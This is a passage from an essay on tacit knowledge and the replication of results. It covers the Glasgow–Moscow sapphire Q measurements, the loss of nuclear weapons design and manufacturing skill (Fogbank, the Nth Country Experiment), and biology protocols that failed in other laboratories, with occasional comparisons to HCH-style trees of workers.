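where *v* is the speed of waves along the wire. The loss becomes very large when the wire is a whole number of half-wavelengths long, because the wire then resonates with the crystal and drains it. These resonances are *v*/2*l* apart in frequency. Bourhill and colleagues found that a speed of 2,200 metres a second fitted their niobium wire. At that speed a 10-centimetre wire has a resonance every 11,000 cycles a second and a 2-centimetre wire only every 55,000, so an experimenter with a short wire is much less likely to hit one by accident.

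A reader of the formula would know that length mattered but would still have a lot to work out. Locke and colleagues, who worked in Perth, measured a *Q* of 1.0 × 10⁸ with a clean niobium wire 37.5 millimetres long and 2.9 × 10⁷ with another that was half a millimetre longer. According to Bourhill and colleagues, even the Moscow group found that the formula agreed only roughly with experiment, and measured values almost ten times higher than it predicted. The Moscow book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension. Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic diagram, in which the length has no significance. A caption telling readers to keep the thread this short would have removed the doubt.

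The clamp has to grip the thread sharply where the thread enters it, but not so sharply that it cuts through. Published accounts had already described this principle, but they had not conveyed how much care the clamp needs. The Glasgow physicists saw that only when Checkhov kept making minute adjustments to it. Collins argues that we have no exact language for degrees of care, so people have to learn them by being shown.

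The Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire to hold the crystal. Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk thread, since the Russians had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower values. Polished tungsten wire could give values perhaps twice as high as silk, but it was much harder to clamp. Donald thought silk was more forgiving because the clamp could squash it a little. A letter naming the thread, with a few metres enclosed, would have helped a great deal with this part of the method.

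One of Collins's examples is the grease on the thread that holds the crystal. Braginsky and his colleagues had written that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal. The Glasgow group had used Apiezon, a commercial laboratory grease, but changed to lard after watching Checkhov. He showed them two ways to grease the thread. They could rub lard on a thicker Italian thread, wipe most of it off, hang the crystal from it to leave a thin track of lard, and then rehang the crystal with the fine thread in that track. Or they could run the fine thread behind an ear or across the bridge of the nose. Only some people had suitable skin for this, and the notebooks recorded whether a thread carried "Fred-grease" or "George-grease".

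In Perth, Locke and colleagues compared clean and greased crystals at four wire lengths and found that grease raised *Q* by 1.5 to 5.5 times. The improvement was smallest at the best length, so grease partly makes up for a badly chosen length. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that the crystal wobbles if there is too much grease, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. He could judge by eye whether the band left on the crystal was about right.

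Collins wrote in a short summary of the study that the exact way to use the thread and the grease was "too subtle to describe". At most, this is true of the amount of grease, because his article describes both methods clearly enough for a reader to try them. Even the amount may have been hard to describe mainly because nobody had measured it. Collins doesn't report that anyone weighed the lard or put the band under a microscope. An instruction such as "a band this wide" might have worked, or might have failed because threads and skins vary.

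The table shows how Collins classified these lessons and what a writer could have done about each. He doesn't give patience its own category, but his argument about the care needed in clamping also applies to it.

| Lesson | Collins's category | Already in print? | Could more writing have conveyed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Ostensive, by the argument about care | Convention leaves it out | Partly, as a number of attempts |
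| Rougher vacuum for trial runs | Concealed or mismatched salience | Unlikely | Yes, in a sentence |
| Short suspension | Concealed or mismatched salience | Partly, as a formula and a drawing | Yes, in a sentence |
| Clamping | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized | The principle, yes | Partly |
| Silk thread | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized | Collins does not say | Mostly, with a sample of thread |
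| Grease | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized | That it matters, and pork fat as an example | The method yes, the amount perhaps |

Collins found no uncognized knowledge among the lessons, because both groups already shared the general language of physics. The case is therefore weaker evidence for knowledge that nobody can write down than its fame suggests. It is better evidence that people can read a correct statement without knowing how much weight to give it.

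Some of the lessons reached later documents. Willems and Busby (2003), two Caltech physicists, say in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting* that they polished their metal wires and greased them with lard. They measured values of 200 million or more on two 40-kilogram sapphires. They don't say how much lard they used or how they learned to use it, so their success doesn't show that the written advice was enough.

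### Trusting a result before seeing it

Researchers who fail to repeat a result have to decide whether to keep trying, arrange a visit, give up or announce that they can't confirm the claim. How long they persist depends on how likely they think the claim is to be true. One physicist told Collins that lining up a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would ever believe it could work unless they already knew it could.

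Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Moscow results. A high *Q* for sapphire contradicted no law of physics, and Braginsky was well known in the field, partly because the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had championed him for two decades. But every value above 10⁸ came from Moscow, and an American physicist told Collins that this had caused some doubt. The Russians had also let people think they might have special crystals developed for military use.

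The Glasgow group decided to trust the Russians after a few days in Moscow in 1998. It saw no high *Q* there, but it saw how carefully the Russians worked and judged them to be honest. The group stayed confident through the failed week in Glasgow, the 20 suspensions and the news about the wrong crystal. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence of events almost as a disproof.

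Donald had better evidence for trusting Checkhov than his explanation, "you either trust them or you don't", suggests. The changes Checkhov suggested to the apparatus improved the readings, and the ones he warned against made things worse. Someone who repeatedly predicts correctly what an apparatus will do probably understands it, and a correspondent could build up the same record by letter, though more slowly. A worker in a tree like HCH who knows each colleague only through a single message has no such record.

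Collins concludes that trust leads to successful repetition more than the other way round. This is plausible for Glasgow, where the visits led the group to redouble its efforts, but he has no comparable case of a laboratory that lost faith and stopped. Trust of this kind could also have kept the group working for years on a false claim. Trusting the Moscow values was a reasonable bet because nearly all errors lower the reading, so 20 poor readings were very weak evidence against them.

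That asymmetry also kept the case out of what Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Scientists normally judge whether someone did an experiment properly by whether it gave the right result. This test fails when they disagree about the right result, because they need to know the answer to tell which laboratories did the experiment well, and they need to know which laboratories did it well to find the answer. Collins gives the early search for gravitational waves as an example. A physicist whose detector found nothing might have shown that there was nothing to find, or might have built a poor detector.

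With sapphire, everyone agreed that a higher reading meant a better measurement. Unless the experimenters had committed fraud, which Collins says would have been very easy, a single reading above 10⁸ was enough to show that they had succeeded. The problem did come up on a small scale with the crystal Checkhov left behind, because nobody in Glasgow could tell whether the low readings came from the crystal or from the way they had hung it. The written records in the Moscow notebooks settled the question.

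### A success reported from Australia

Near the end of his article, Collins mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian results independently, using a tungsten wire. If this group had no help from Moscow or Glasgow, then a competent laboratory could repeat the results without personal contact, using the published literature and its own experiments, only a month or so after the laboratory that had been taught.

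However, Collins gives the Australians only half a sentence and does not say what they had read, whom they had talked to or what value they reached. The later paper by Locke and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. They reached 1.4 × 10⁸ at room temperature with niobium wire, but their best value with tungsten was only 6 × 10⁷. They credit the Moscow book for the formula about wire length and for the observation that the surface under the wire matters, but they found the best wire by trying nylon, tantalum, tungsten and niobium in turn. They seem to have used the book to decide what to vary and then found the right values themselves, though they may have had conversations they did not mention.

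Other physicists found ways to avoid the difficulty. Collins mentions an unnamed American group that measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. Smith and Swords (2000), working with colleagues at Syracuse University, describe a method that may be the one he meant. They hung a glass rod below a series of weights that kept it from rubbing against its support, and reached a *Q* of 57 million. Bourhill and colleagues later shaped a sapphire crystal like a dumbbell and hung it by its narrow neck, which hardly moves in the vibrations they wanted. Without any grease, they reached a *Q* of about 80 million at a higher frequency. The product of *Q* and frequency, a common measure of quality, equalled that of the best sapphire results they knew of. Their design replaced some of the skill that Checkhov had taught in person.

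### Saying how many attempts it took

Collins ends by proposing that papers state how hard a result was to get the first time and how hard it still is. He calls this a second-order measure of skill because it describes how difficult the skill is, not how to exercise it. In his invented example, researchers needed 17 months and about 165 day-long runs for their first success. They now succeed with most new samples in about seven two-hour runs, and a diagram shows how the last ten samples varied.

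Two or three such sentences would have put in writing much of what Donald called patience. They would also have helped the Glasgow group interpret its failures. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success. A beginner with a 1 in 165 chance would have about an 89 per cent chance of failing twenty times in a row, so twenty failures would mean almost nothing. A group with an expert's 1 in 7 chance would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing that often, so something would probably be wrong with the crystal or the claim. Real chances change as people learn, but a reader without figures can't make even this rough comparison.

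Collins concedes that under present conventions such a statement would look like weakness, because scientists usually write as if their experiments had been easy. Readers also couldn't learn from it what to change between attempts. With such a statement, the Glasgow physicists would have known to keep trying after the twentieth suspension, but they might still have used piano wire.

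## Keeping nuclear weapons skill when the designers retire

When the Glasgow physicists could not match the Moscow measurements, they could ask Checkhov to come back. A laboratory loses that option once the people with the skill have retired or died. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have faced this problem since the United States stopped testing its weapons in the early 1990s. Their new staff have far more to read than the builders of the TEA laser had, and the people who wrote it had little reason to hide things from colleagues with the right clearance.

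The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that archives and computer programs may not be enough to preserve the skill of designing nuclear weapons. These would survive if a country stopped designing weapons, but designers learned the judgement needed to use them by working beside experienced designers and seeing what happened in tests. After a gap of perhaps two generations, nobody would have that judgement. A country that wanted weapons again would have to reinvent part of the skill, so in a limited sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented.

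In the reprint in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The tools work, but nobody can be sure the archaeologists make them as Palaeolithic people did.

### Judgement that would not go into a textbook

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. They asked only about unclassified matters, and about how designers work rather than what they design.

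By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer programs that could not fully predict how a weapon would behave, although they made much of the work look like something people could write down. These programs, which designers called codes, had 100,000 to a million lines, and the basic physics in them was not in dispute. One designer said that the codes explained 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only 50. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured result. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were done to check the models rather than to try out a weapon.

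Designers used "judgement" to mean knowing when to trust the computer codes and which small changes in a weapon mattered. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty in 1976. Another estimated about seventy. If designers work for 25 years after ten years of training, maintaining a group of fifty requires two new designers every year and about twenty people in training.

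One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that the knowledge resists writing. But "too dynamic" could also mean that the knowledge changed faster than he could revise the book, which would make it difficult to write down, but not impossible.

The people who made the weapons also relied on knowledge that the documents left out. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one account saying that the documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, that workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps, and that specifying everything would have been an infinite task. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant reported it to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon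 system.

The designers could therefore judge scratches from a distance, one at a time, even if they could not have written a rule to cover every scratch. A tree like HCH could use an expert in the same way, by sending a question and getting a verdict back. The worker who received the verdict would be no better at judging the next scratch, so the tree would need the expert every time.

Designers who say that nothing can replace testing and experience are also defending their jobs, and some were arguing against a ban on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory members who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists did not claim their programs were enough, though they had most to gain from saying so. Spinardi (1998) later accepted in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute what such knowledge consists of and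 how much it matters, and that their disagreements follow their interests. The sociologist Benjamin Sims sees tacit knowledge as produced in dealings between groups rather than held by each expert. The scratch reports fit his view quite well, because neither the plant nor the laboratory could have decided alone which parts were acceptable.

### Starting from somebody else's design

If documents were enough, a country that obtained a good description of a working bomb should have been able to copy it quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi tested this prediction against the history of national programmes. The dates below are theirs, and some are approximate.

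| Programme | Start to first test | Years | Written help with the design | Help in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1942–1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet | 1945–1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy | None |
| British | 1947–1952 | 5 | Manual compiled from memory | Team members had worked at Los Alamos |
| French | 1955–1960 | 5 | None known | None known |
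| Chinese | 1955–1964 | 9 | Papers that Soviet advisers left behind | Very little |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from documents supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, somebody asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

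Britain's bomb project had Fuchs and other scientists who had been at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part of the project and often did not know how to make what they could describe. In 1944, planners expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

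American officials said China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon that had already worked, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official remarked that having the cookbook does not mean your first cake will succeed.

These histories support the argument less firmly than the table suggests. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which took a large share of the time and money, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot separate this from the design work. The comparison between the Soviet and British programmes even counts against the argument, since the British team had experienced members but took a year longer. This could be because Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff.

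These countries' success is the more serious difficulty for the argument. Collins knew of nobody who had built a TEA laser without contact with an earlier builder, but the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without extensive contact with people who had designed one before. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, the first test in every foreign programme worked. They call this reinvention, which seems right. Their success also means that a large, well-funded group with its own laboratories can recover missing skill by experiment. It also helped to know that somebody else had succeeded, because governments then knew the money would not be wasted and scientists knew which approaches they could drop.

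Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. One of his examples is Livermore, which opened in 1952. Its designers had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done, and the records could not have shown its designers how to make a different idea work.

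Even a delay can matter politically. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Three physicists and the open literature

In the 1960s, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to acquire a bomb. According to the science magazine Nautilus, declassified documents give the aim as finding out whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. The laboratory picked three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about the subject, and they produced a design on paper.

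The experiment is a problem for the view that designers can learn only from other designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and scientists waiting for their security clearance, also drafted roughly feasible designs. The ten years of training that designers described may be necessary for the sophisticated weapons they worked on, in which small changes can have large effects. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that such changes matter less in simpler designs.

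The three physicists had already learned physics from other physicists, so they brought to the library whatever that training gives people besides facts. Similarly, the nodes of HCH all start with everything their one human knows.

Nobody built what they designed, so the experiment did not test whether their design contained enough information to build it. Physicists have misjudged the step from design to construction before. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had a staff of several thousand, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

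### A process that nobody could restart

The Fogbank episode shows that an organisation can lose the ability to manufacture something it has made before. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States made in the 1980s and needed again about twenty years later to refurbish old warheads. The agency in charge found that it no longer knew how to make it. Ink 19's *Doh! We forgot how to make the bomb!* (2009) quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as explaining that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. This delayed the refurbishment by more than a year.

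Some of the agency's staff tried to reconstruct the old process from surviving material, documents and facilities while others worked on a substitute, according to an article for software developers on MSDN (2016). The reconstruction eventually succeeded, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

Los Alamos published its account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. According to the summary in *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the laboratory monitoring group Nukewatch, the trouble came from an impurity. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had never recognized that it mattered. Because this knowledge was unrecognized, a successor who telephoned them after they retired would not have learned of it either.

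The auditors' complaint about Fogbank was that there were few records to begin with, though the case is often told as one in which records failed. Fuller records might have helped. A log of everything that went into the process, including things nobody thought important, could have given the later team ideas about what to vary.

Nukewatch recalls that advocates of new warheads used the episode to argue that the country could not go on refurbishing old ones, because the necessary skills were disappearing. But Nukewatch concludes from the recovery that existing programmes are good enough once somebody gives them priority.

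### Training designers who cannot test

The United States had already stopped testing once, for three years from 1958. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the pause people relied on the codes more and trusted them more, particularly as senior staff left. One said that people began to lose touch with reality. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

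The codes were no worse after those three years, but fewer people were left who knew where they went wrong, and no results came in to contradict them. A tree of workers who can only write to one another would always be in this position unless someone outside it ran experiments and sent in the results.

The current pause in nuclear testing has lasted more than thirty years. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory, describes designers who have moved into simulated testing and are trying to train a new generation to maintain devices it cannot test. Because laboratories no longer build new designs, small decisions have become frightening. Even a new glue in an old weapon can leave a team unsure whether the weapon will still work. The designers also have to adapt old codes for new purposes and make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that has sat in filing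 cabinets for decades. Although the data is explicit, the people reading it have never seen a test.

Some of the departing experience was concentrated in very few people. Fialka's *Wall Street Journal* report, *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, gives the example of John Richter, who could claim 42 tested warheads when he retired from Los Alamos, at a time when China's entire programme had tested 45.

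Twenty-two leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the problem. One of them predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons they could not test, especially weapons they had designed themselves. Someone also suggested that the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons if the laboratories could not test them, and the record of the meeting contains no objection to this.

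Nobody outside the laboratories can easily tell how much of the skill has survived. Collins could tell whether a TEA laser worked by checking if it made the wall smoke. Designers could once check a weapon in a similar way by testing it, although a successful test did not prove that they understood why it worked. Today they can run partial experiments and compare their codes with old data, but they can no longer check their judgement with a full test.

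### Two million documents and a mentor

In the 1990s Los Alamos began an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project. Scientists there told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that without the archive the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. The laboratory's recent efforts are larger and rely partly on language models. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of the laboratory's magazine, describes a tool called Terrier that lets staff search more than two million classified documents. Terrier's makers had estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of papers.

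That estimate describes knowledge that is reachable with a lot of work, which more workers or faster ones can do. Terrier's developers started by interviewing weapons experts and mapping the connections between the main concepts. Language models now summarize the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Users who ask a question get relevant documents rather than an answer written by the model.

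Terrier's technical lead considers the new approach much faster than mapping the experts' knowledge from scratch. But a model that searches the archive can find only what is in it, while an interviewer can ask about things nobody wrote down. She also says that most of the people who created the information are no longer at the laboratory, so readers with follow-up questions often have nobody to ask.

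Kritter (2026), in *The knowledge issue*, gives the best case for written records. He runs the division that manages the laboratory's data, and his example is the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made weapon components for decades before it closed. Its workers documented every process in detail, and he says those documents help the laboratory make better decisions today. In the same letter, he also stresses mentoring for lessons that people cannot find in manuals or databases.

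Besides the plant's documents, Los Alamos had a manager named Gibbs who had worked at Rocky Flats. According to an article by the laboratory, he stayed at the plant until it closed in 2005, joined the laboratory's senior leadership in 2018 and retired in 2021. He called his manufacturing experience at the plant "key" to his work. It is hard to say how much the laboratory could have done with the records alone.

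The laboratory also records its staff talking about what it calls the "art and craft" of their work. Overmyer, who makes the recordings, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that a machinist with 40 years' experience knows how a part smells when it is right and how the sparks should look. She does not expect a recording to replace hands-on work. Trainees cannot smell the part in a recording, but they learn before the machinist retires that the smell is worth noticing.

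## Biology protocols that failed in other laboratories

Biologists exchange protocols, the written procedures for experiments, all the time. Protocols often fail when another laboratory tries them, even though students learn many of the techniques in their first years in a laboratory. The person who wrote a protocol is usually still at work and can answer an email, whereas most of the people who had made Fogbank were gone by the time anyone needed it again. In a few cases, biologists have spent long enough on a failure to find out why it happened.

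### One name for many procedures

Genetic engineers often need plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. To collect them, a technician breaks the bacteria open and separates the rings from everything else, a procedure called a "plasmid prep". The sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch studied it in *The Sociology of a Genetic Engineering Technique* (1992) and found that, although the procedure was routine, every laboratory performed it differently.

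The variety did little harm, and nobody had to find out which steps were necessary, because a biologist can soon check whether a prep has produced plasmids. Jordan and Lynch use both "ritual" and "rationality" in their subtitle, and both words fit. A technician who keeps an unexplained step because the prep has always worked with it is being sensible. Testing each step would take time away from the experiment that needs the DNA, but without those tests the technician can't tell a colleague which steps matter.

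Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating looked at a harder technique in *Going Monoclonal* (1988). To get an endless supply of a single antibody, biologists fuse an antibody-producing cell from a mouse with a cancer cell that keeps dividing. Practitioners spoke of the "art" and "magic" of this work, which could refer to manual skill, a good batch of some ingredient or luck. An ethnographer can record that two laboratories work differently, but finding out which difference matters requires changing one thing at a time.

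### A year to find the stirring speed

*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines and colleagues, 2014) describes two cancer laboratories that used the same tissues and the same protocol but could not get similar results. Mina Bissell's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a group in Boston were both studying cells from human breast tissue. They broke the tissue down into single cells and sorted these with a machine that identifies each type by its fluorescent labels, a method called FACS.

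According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research a cautionary tale* (2014), two groups took a year to trace a problem with a protocol to how fast each group stirred the tissue while it was breaking down. The biologists Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips retold the case in *Nature* in 2017. One group had stirred vigorously and the other had rocked the tissue gently for a long time, and they noticed the difference only when they worked side by side.

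As with the sapphire visits, people discovered by watching a detail they had missed when reading, although it would have been very easy to write down. Neither group was hiding its stirring speed, and either could have given it at once if asked. This is a pure case of mismatched salience. David Crotty, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen article, suggests that the search took so long because breaking up tissue is such a basic step that everyone suspected the more complicated ones first.

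A member of a team then preparing to repeat published cancer experiments disagreed with Crotty in the comments. He thought that an independent laboratory would have found the difference immediately by comparing the two protocols. Another reader answered that the groups had compared their protocols and found nothing. The team member's objection still has some merit. He wrote that the professional facilities his team used document exactly how they do each step, unlike most academic laboratories. A technician who has to fill in a stirring speed before starting will notice that the protocol doesn't give one, and will write to ask.

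Some of Crotty's other stories don't fit the idea that skill travels with people. He knows of at least two laboratories that moved to new universities and then couldn't repeat their own results. Both eventually found that slight differences in the local water had altered their solutions. The researchers had taken all their knowledge with them, tacit and explicit, and still failed because nobody had known that the old water mattered. These anecdotes lack names and dates, but they suggest that not every failure to repeat a result is a failure to pass on knowledge.

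*Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* (2016) compares ways of extracting cells from the mammary glands of mice. A slow overnight digestion with gentle enzymes worked reliably, while faster published methods released very few of the basal cells the researchers wanted. They concluded that good results were hard to get "without knowing every bit of details from the original authors", not that the fast methods were wrong.

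In January 2025, *Reproducibility and Consistency of Isolation Protocols for Fibroblasts, Smooth Muscle Cells* reported a similar failure with the epithelial cells that line the human vagina. The researchers tested 13 protocols. One, from a 2008 rabbit study, did not give the enzyme concentrations, the shaking conditions or the centrifuge speed. The team tried a range of concentrations and took the other settings from a second report and from protocols for other cells, without success. A 2018 study of human tissue gave the concentrations but not the centrifuge settings. Using the same enzymes at the same concentrations, the team got lumps of debris that didn't grow.

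The team had also used a different growth medium, and rabbits and humans differ biologically, so the missing settings are only one possible explanation. If three settings are missing and each has five plausible values, testing that explanation could take 125 combinations, and every attempt uses up tissue from a patient. Publishing the three values would have made this search unnecessary.

### 193 experiments and their authors

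The team whose member argued with Crotty later measured how common such gaps are. Its Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports how far the project got. For each experiment, the team tried to write a complete protocol from the published paper and rated how much it still had to ask the authors.

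The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology could not write a complete protocol for any of 193 experiments from the published papers alone. It needed few clarifications for 17 experiments, some or a moderate number for 137, and strong or extreme clarification for the other 39. Even in the best group, one experiment's description lacked catalogue numbers for the materials and the density at which the cells were growing. For one of the worst-described experiments, the paper did not give the number of cells injected into each mouse or the exact days of measurement.

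Nearly everything on these lists is a name or a number that somebody in the original laboratory must once have known. Skills that are hard to put into words, the kind of tacit knowledge that most interests sociologists, hardly appear. This is partly because a team working from paper can list the gaps it notices, but won't notice that it lacks a skill until it starts the experiment.

The team then wrote to the authors, who were extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments (41 per cent). For 17 they gave minimal help, and for 61 (32 per cent) they gave none or did not reply. One of the most helpful groups supplied the stock numbers of its mice, a detailed method for staining tissue, and the results of a test that it had left out of its paper because the journal limited supplementary figures. Others, when asked for details, replied that they had used "a standard procedure". A reader learns almost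 nothing from that answer if cancer laboratories differ as much as the ones that Jordan and Lynch watched.

Once the team had its answers, it submitted its protocols to the journal *eLife* for expert review. The journal always invited at least one original author to take part. It published plans for 87 experiments, and the team started 76 of them. Of these, 25 ran as written. The other 51 needed changes during the lab work, and the team made all the necessary changes in 21 of them.

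One of these experiments tested a drug on mice with tumour cells that glow, which lets researchers follow the disease from outside the body. When the team followed the original timing, the mice fell ill but the team couldn't detect the glow. It had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find a new schedule. In another case the team needed at least 80 per cent of its cells to take up a gene. It obtained new cells and new DNA and followed the original authors' suggestions, but never reached the target and gave up.

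In a tree like HCH, the authors who never replied would have answered, which would remove a large obstacle to writing the protocols. It would help much less with the 51 experiments that went wrong in the lab, because their protocols already included whatever answers the authors had given.

The team completed 50 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, a companion paper, compares 158 effects from those experiments with the original results. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 11 papers whose planned replications the team did not finish. For four of those papers, the team began work but obtained no results.

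The team dropped some cancer experiments that it could have done, because money was short and others were further along. One legal agreement to transfer a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year. The figure of 50 out of 193 is therefore not the share of experiments that can be repeated from paper and correspondence. Failed replications also don't always mean that knowledge was missing. Errington and colleagues say that the original finding may have been mistaken, the new team may have strayed from the protocol without noticing, or the result may have depended on something that neither side had identified. All these explanations remain possible when a tumour doesn't grow as expected, whereas a single high reading settled the matter in the sapphire case.

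### Three worm laboratories and one set of procedures

Much research on ageing uses *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that lives for only a few weeks. Laboratories have often reported that a drug lengthens the worm's life, only for others to find no effect. The US National Institutes of Health and three laboratories, at the Buck Institute in California, Rutgers University and the University of Oregon, set up a programme to test such drugs in all three places at once. An article from the University of Oregon describes the programme's leaders, Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips, as specialists in chemical interventions, ageing and evolutionary genetics respectively.

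When the researchers compared notes, they found extensive differences in how their laboratories prepared the growth medium, raised the bacteria the worms eat, handled the animals and ran the experiments. They recall in their *Nature* article that the laboratories had not even counted age the same way, since some started when the egg was laid and others when it hatched. A laboratory can work like this for years without noticing, because it compares treated worms with its own untreated worms, and the same habits affect both groups.

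Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility*, describe what the programme did about it. The laboratories agreed on detailed written procedures, used the same reagents, and kept their worms in the same model of incubator at 20 °C and 80 per cent humidity. One laboratory froze stocks of worms and sent them to the others, and all three thawed fresh stocks on a fixed schedule. They excluded worms if any of the previous three generations had been starved, contaminated or thawed. Where the field had no standard method, they simply picked one. For example, they treated only adult worms, and added each drug to a plate only after the bacteria on it had stopped multiplying.

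They then measured the lifespans of 22 strains from three species, making 21,143 observations, and worked out how much each possible source contributed to the variation.

| Source of variation in lifespan | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Species and strain | 20% |
| Laboratory, averaged over all strains | None |
| Particular species or strains that lived longer in one laboratory than another | Under 8% |
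| Repeat trials within a laboratory | 9% |
| Plates within the same trial | 6% |
| The person doing the experiment | None |
| Everything else, including chance differences between worms | 57% |

On average, the laboratory a worm lived in made no difference. The laboratories' results also agreed when the programme tested ten drugs on six of the strains. In the Buck Institute's *Longevity-promoting superstar gets revealed* (2017), Driscoll said the laboratories had come close to identical results by documenting everything they did in unprecedented detail, and she wanted journals to stop limiting the length of methods sections.

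Among the biological cases, this is the best evidence that people can write down what laboratories usually leave out of their protocols. But the people who followed these procedures came from the groups that wrote them. They had first compared their habits, and they knew what each line was meant to prevent because they had argued over it. Giving only the document to a fourth laboratory would be a harder test.

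The laboratories' results also agreed better with each other than with earlier studies. Those studies had found that quercetin, valproic acid, aspirin and curcumin lengthened the life of the standard laboratory strain, but the programme found no such effect with any of them. The results for valproic acid may differ because the earlier researchers gave it to worms from conception. Laboratories that share a procedure can compare their results even if the procedure is a poor one, and Lucanic and colleagues say they do not claim theirs is the best.

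They also don't know which of their rules mattered, because they never tested each one separately. In effect, they took the unexplained habits that Jordan and Lynch had seen in every laboratory and made them the same everywhere. This avoids the problem of unrecognized knowledge without solving it, because laboratories that share a habit can get the same results even if nobody knows that the habit matters.

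Standardizing a protocol works only for conditions that somebody thinks to hold constant. When a laboratory repeated a trial a month later, the worms' lifespans could differ from those in the first trial as much as one species' lifespans differ from another's. Three laboratories ran 25 trials on worms of one strain, HK104. The worms were short-lived in 13 trials and long-lived in 12, with little in between. The researchers found no sign that the site, the investigator, the batch of reagents, the temperature or the humidity was responsible. No expert has either explicit or tacit knowledge of what causes the difference.

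### The same cells and drugs at five centres

*A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) describes a second collaboration, in which five American research centres measured the effect of eight drugs on one line of breast cells. One centre first sent the others identical cells, drugs and supplements with a detailed protocol. Each centre then estimated the dose at which each drug halves the cells' growth rate. In the first round, estimates for the same drug differed by a factor of up to 200.

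Genetic differences between stocks of the cells turned out to be a minor factor, though the researchers had expected them to matter. One of the real causes was a sensible substitution in the method of counting living cells. The protocol called for counting them under a microscope, but one centre used a popular test that measures ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and estimated the number of living cells from that. The maximum effect measured by the two methods differed by only 0.03 for the drug neratinib, on a scale from −1 to 1, but by 0.61 for etoposide. A careful technician who had checked the substitution with neratinib alone would have concluded that it was safe.

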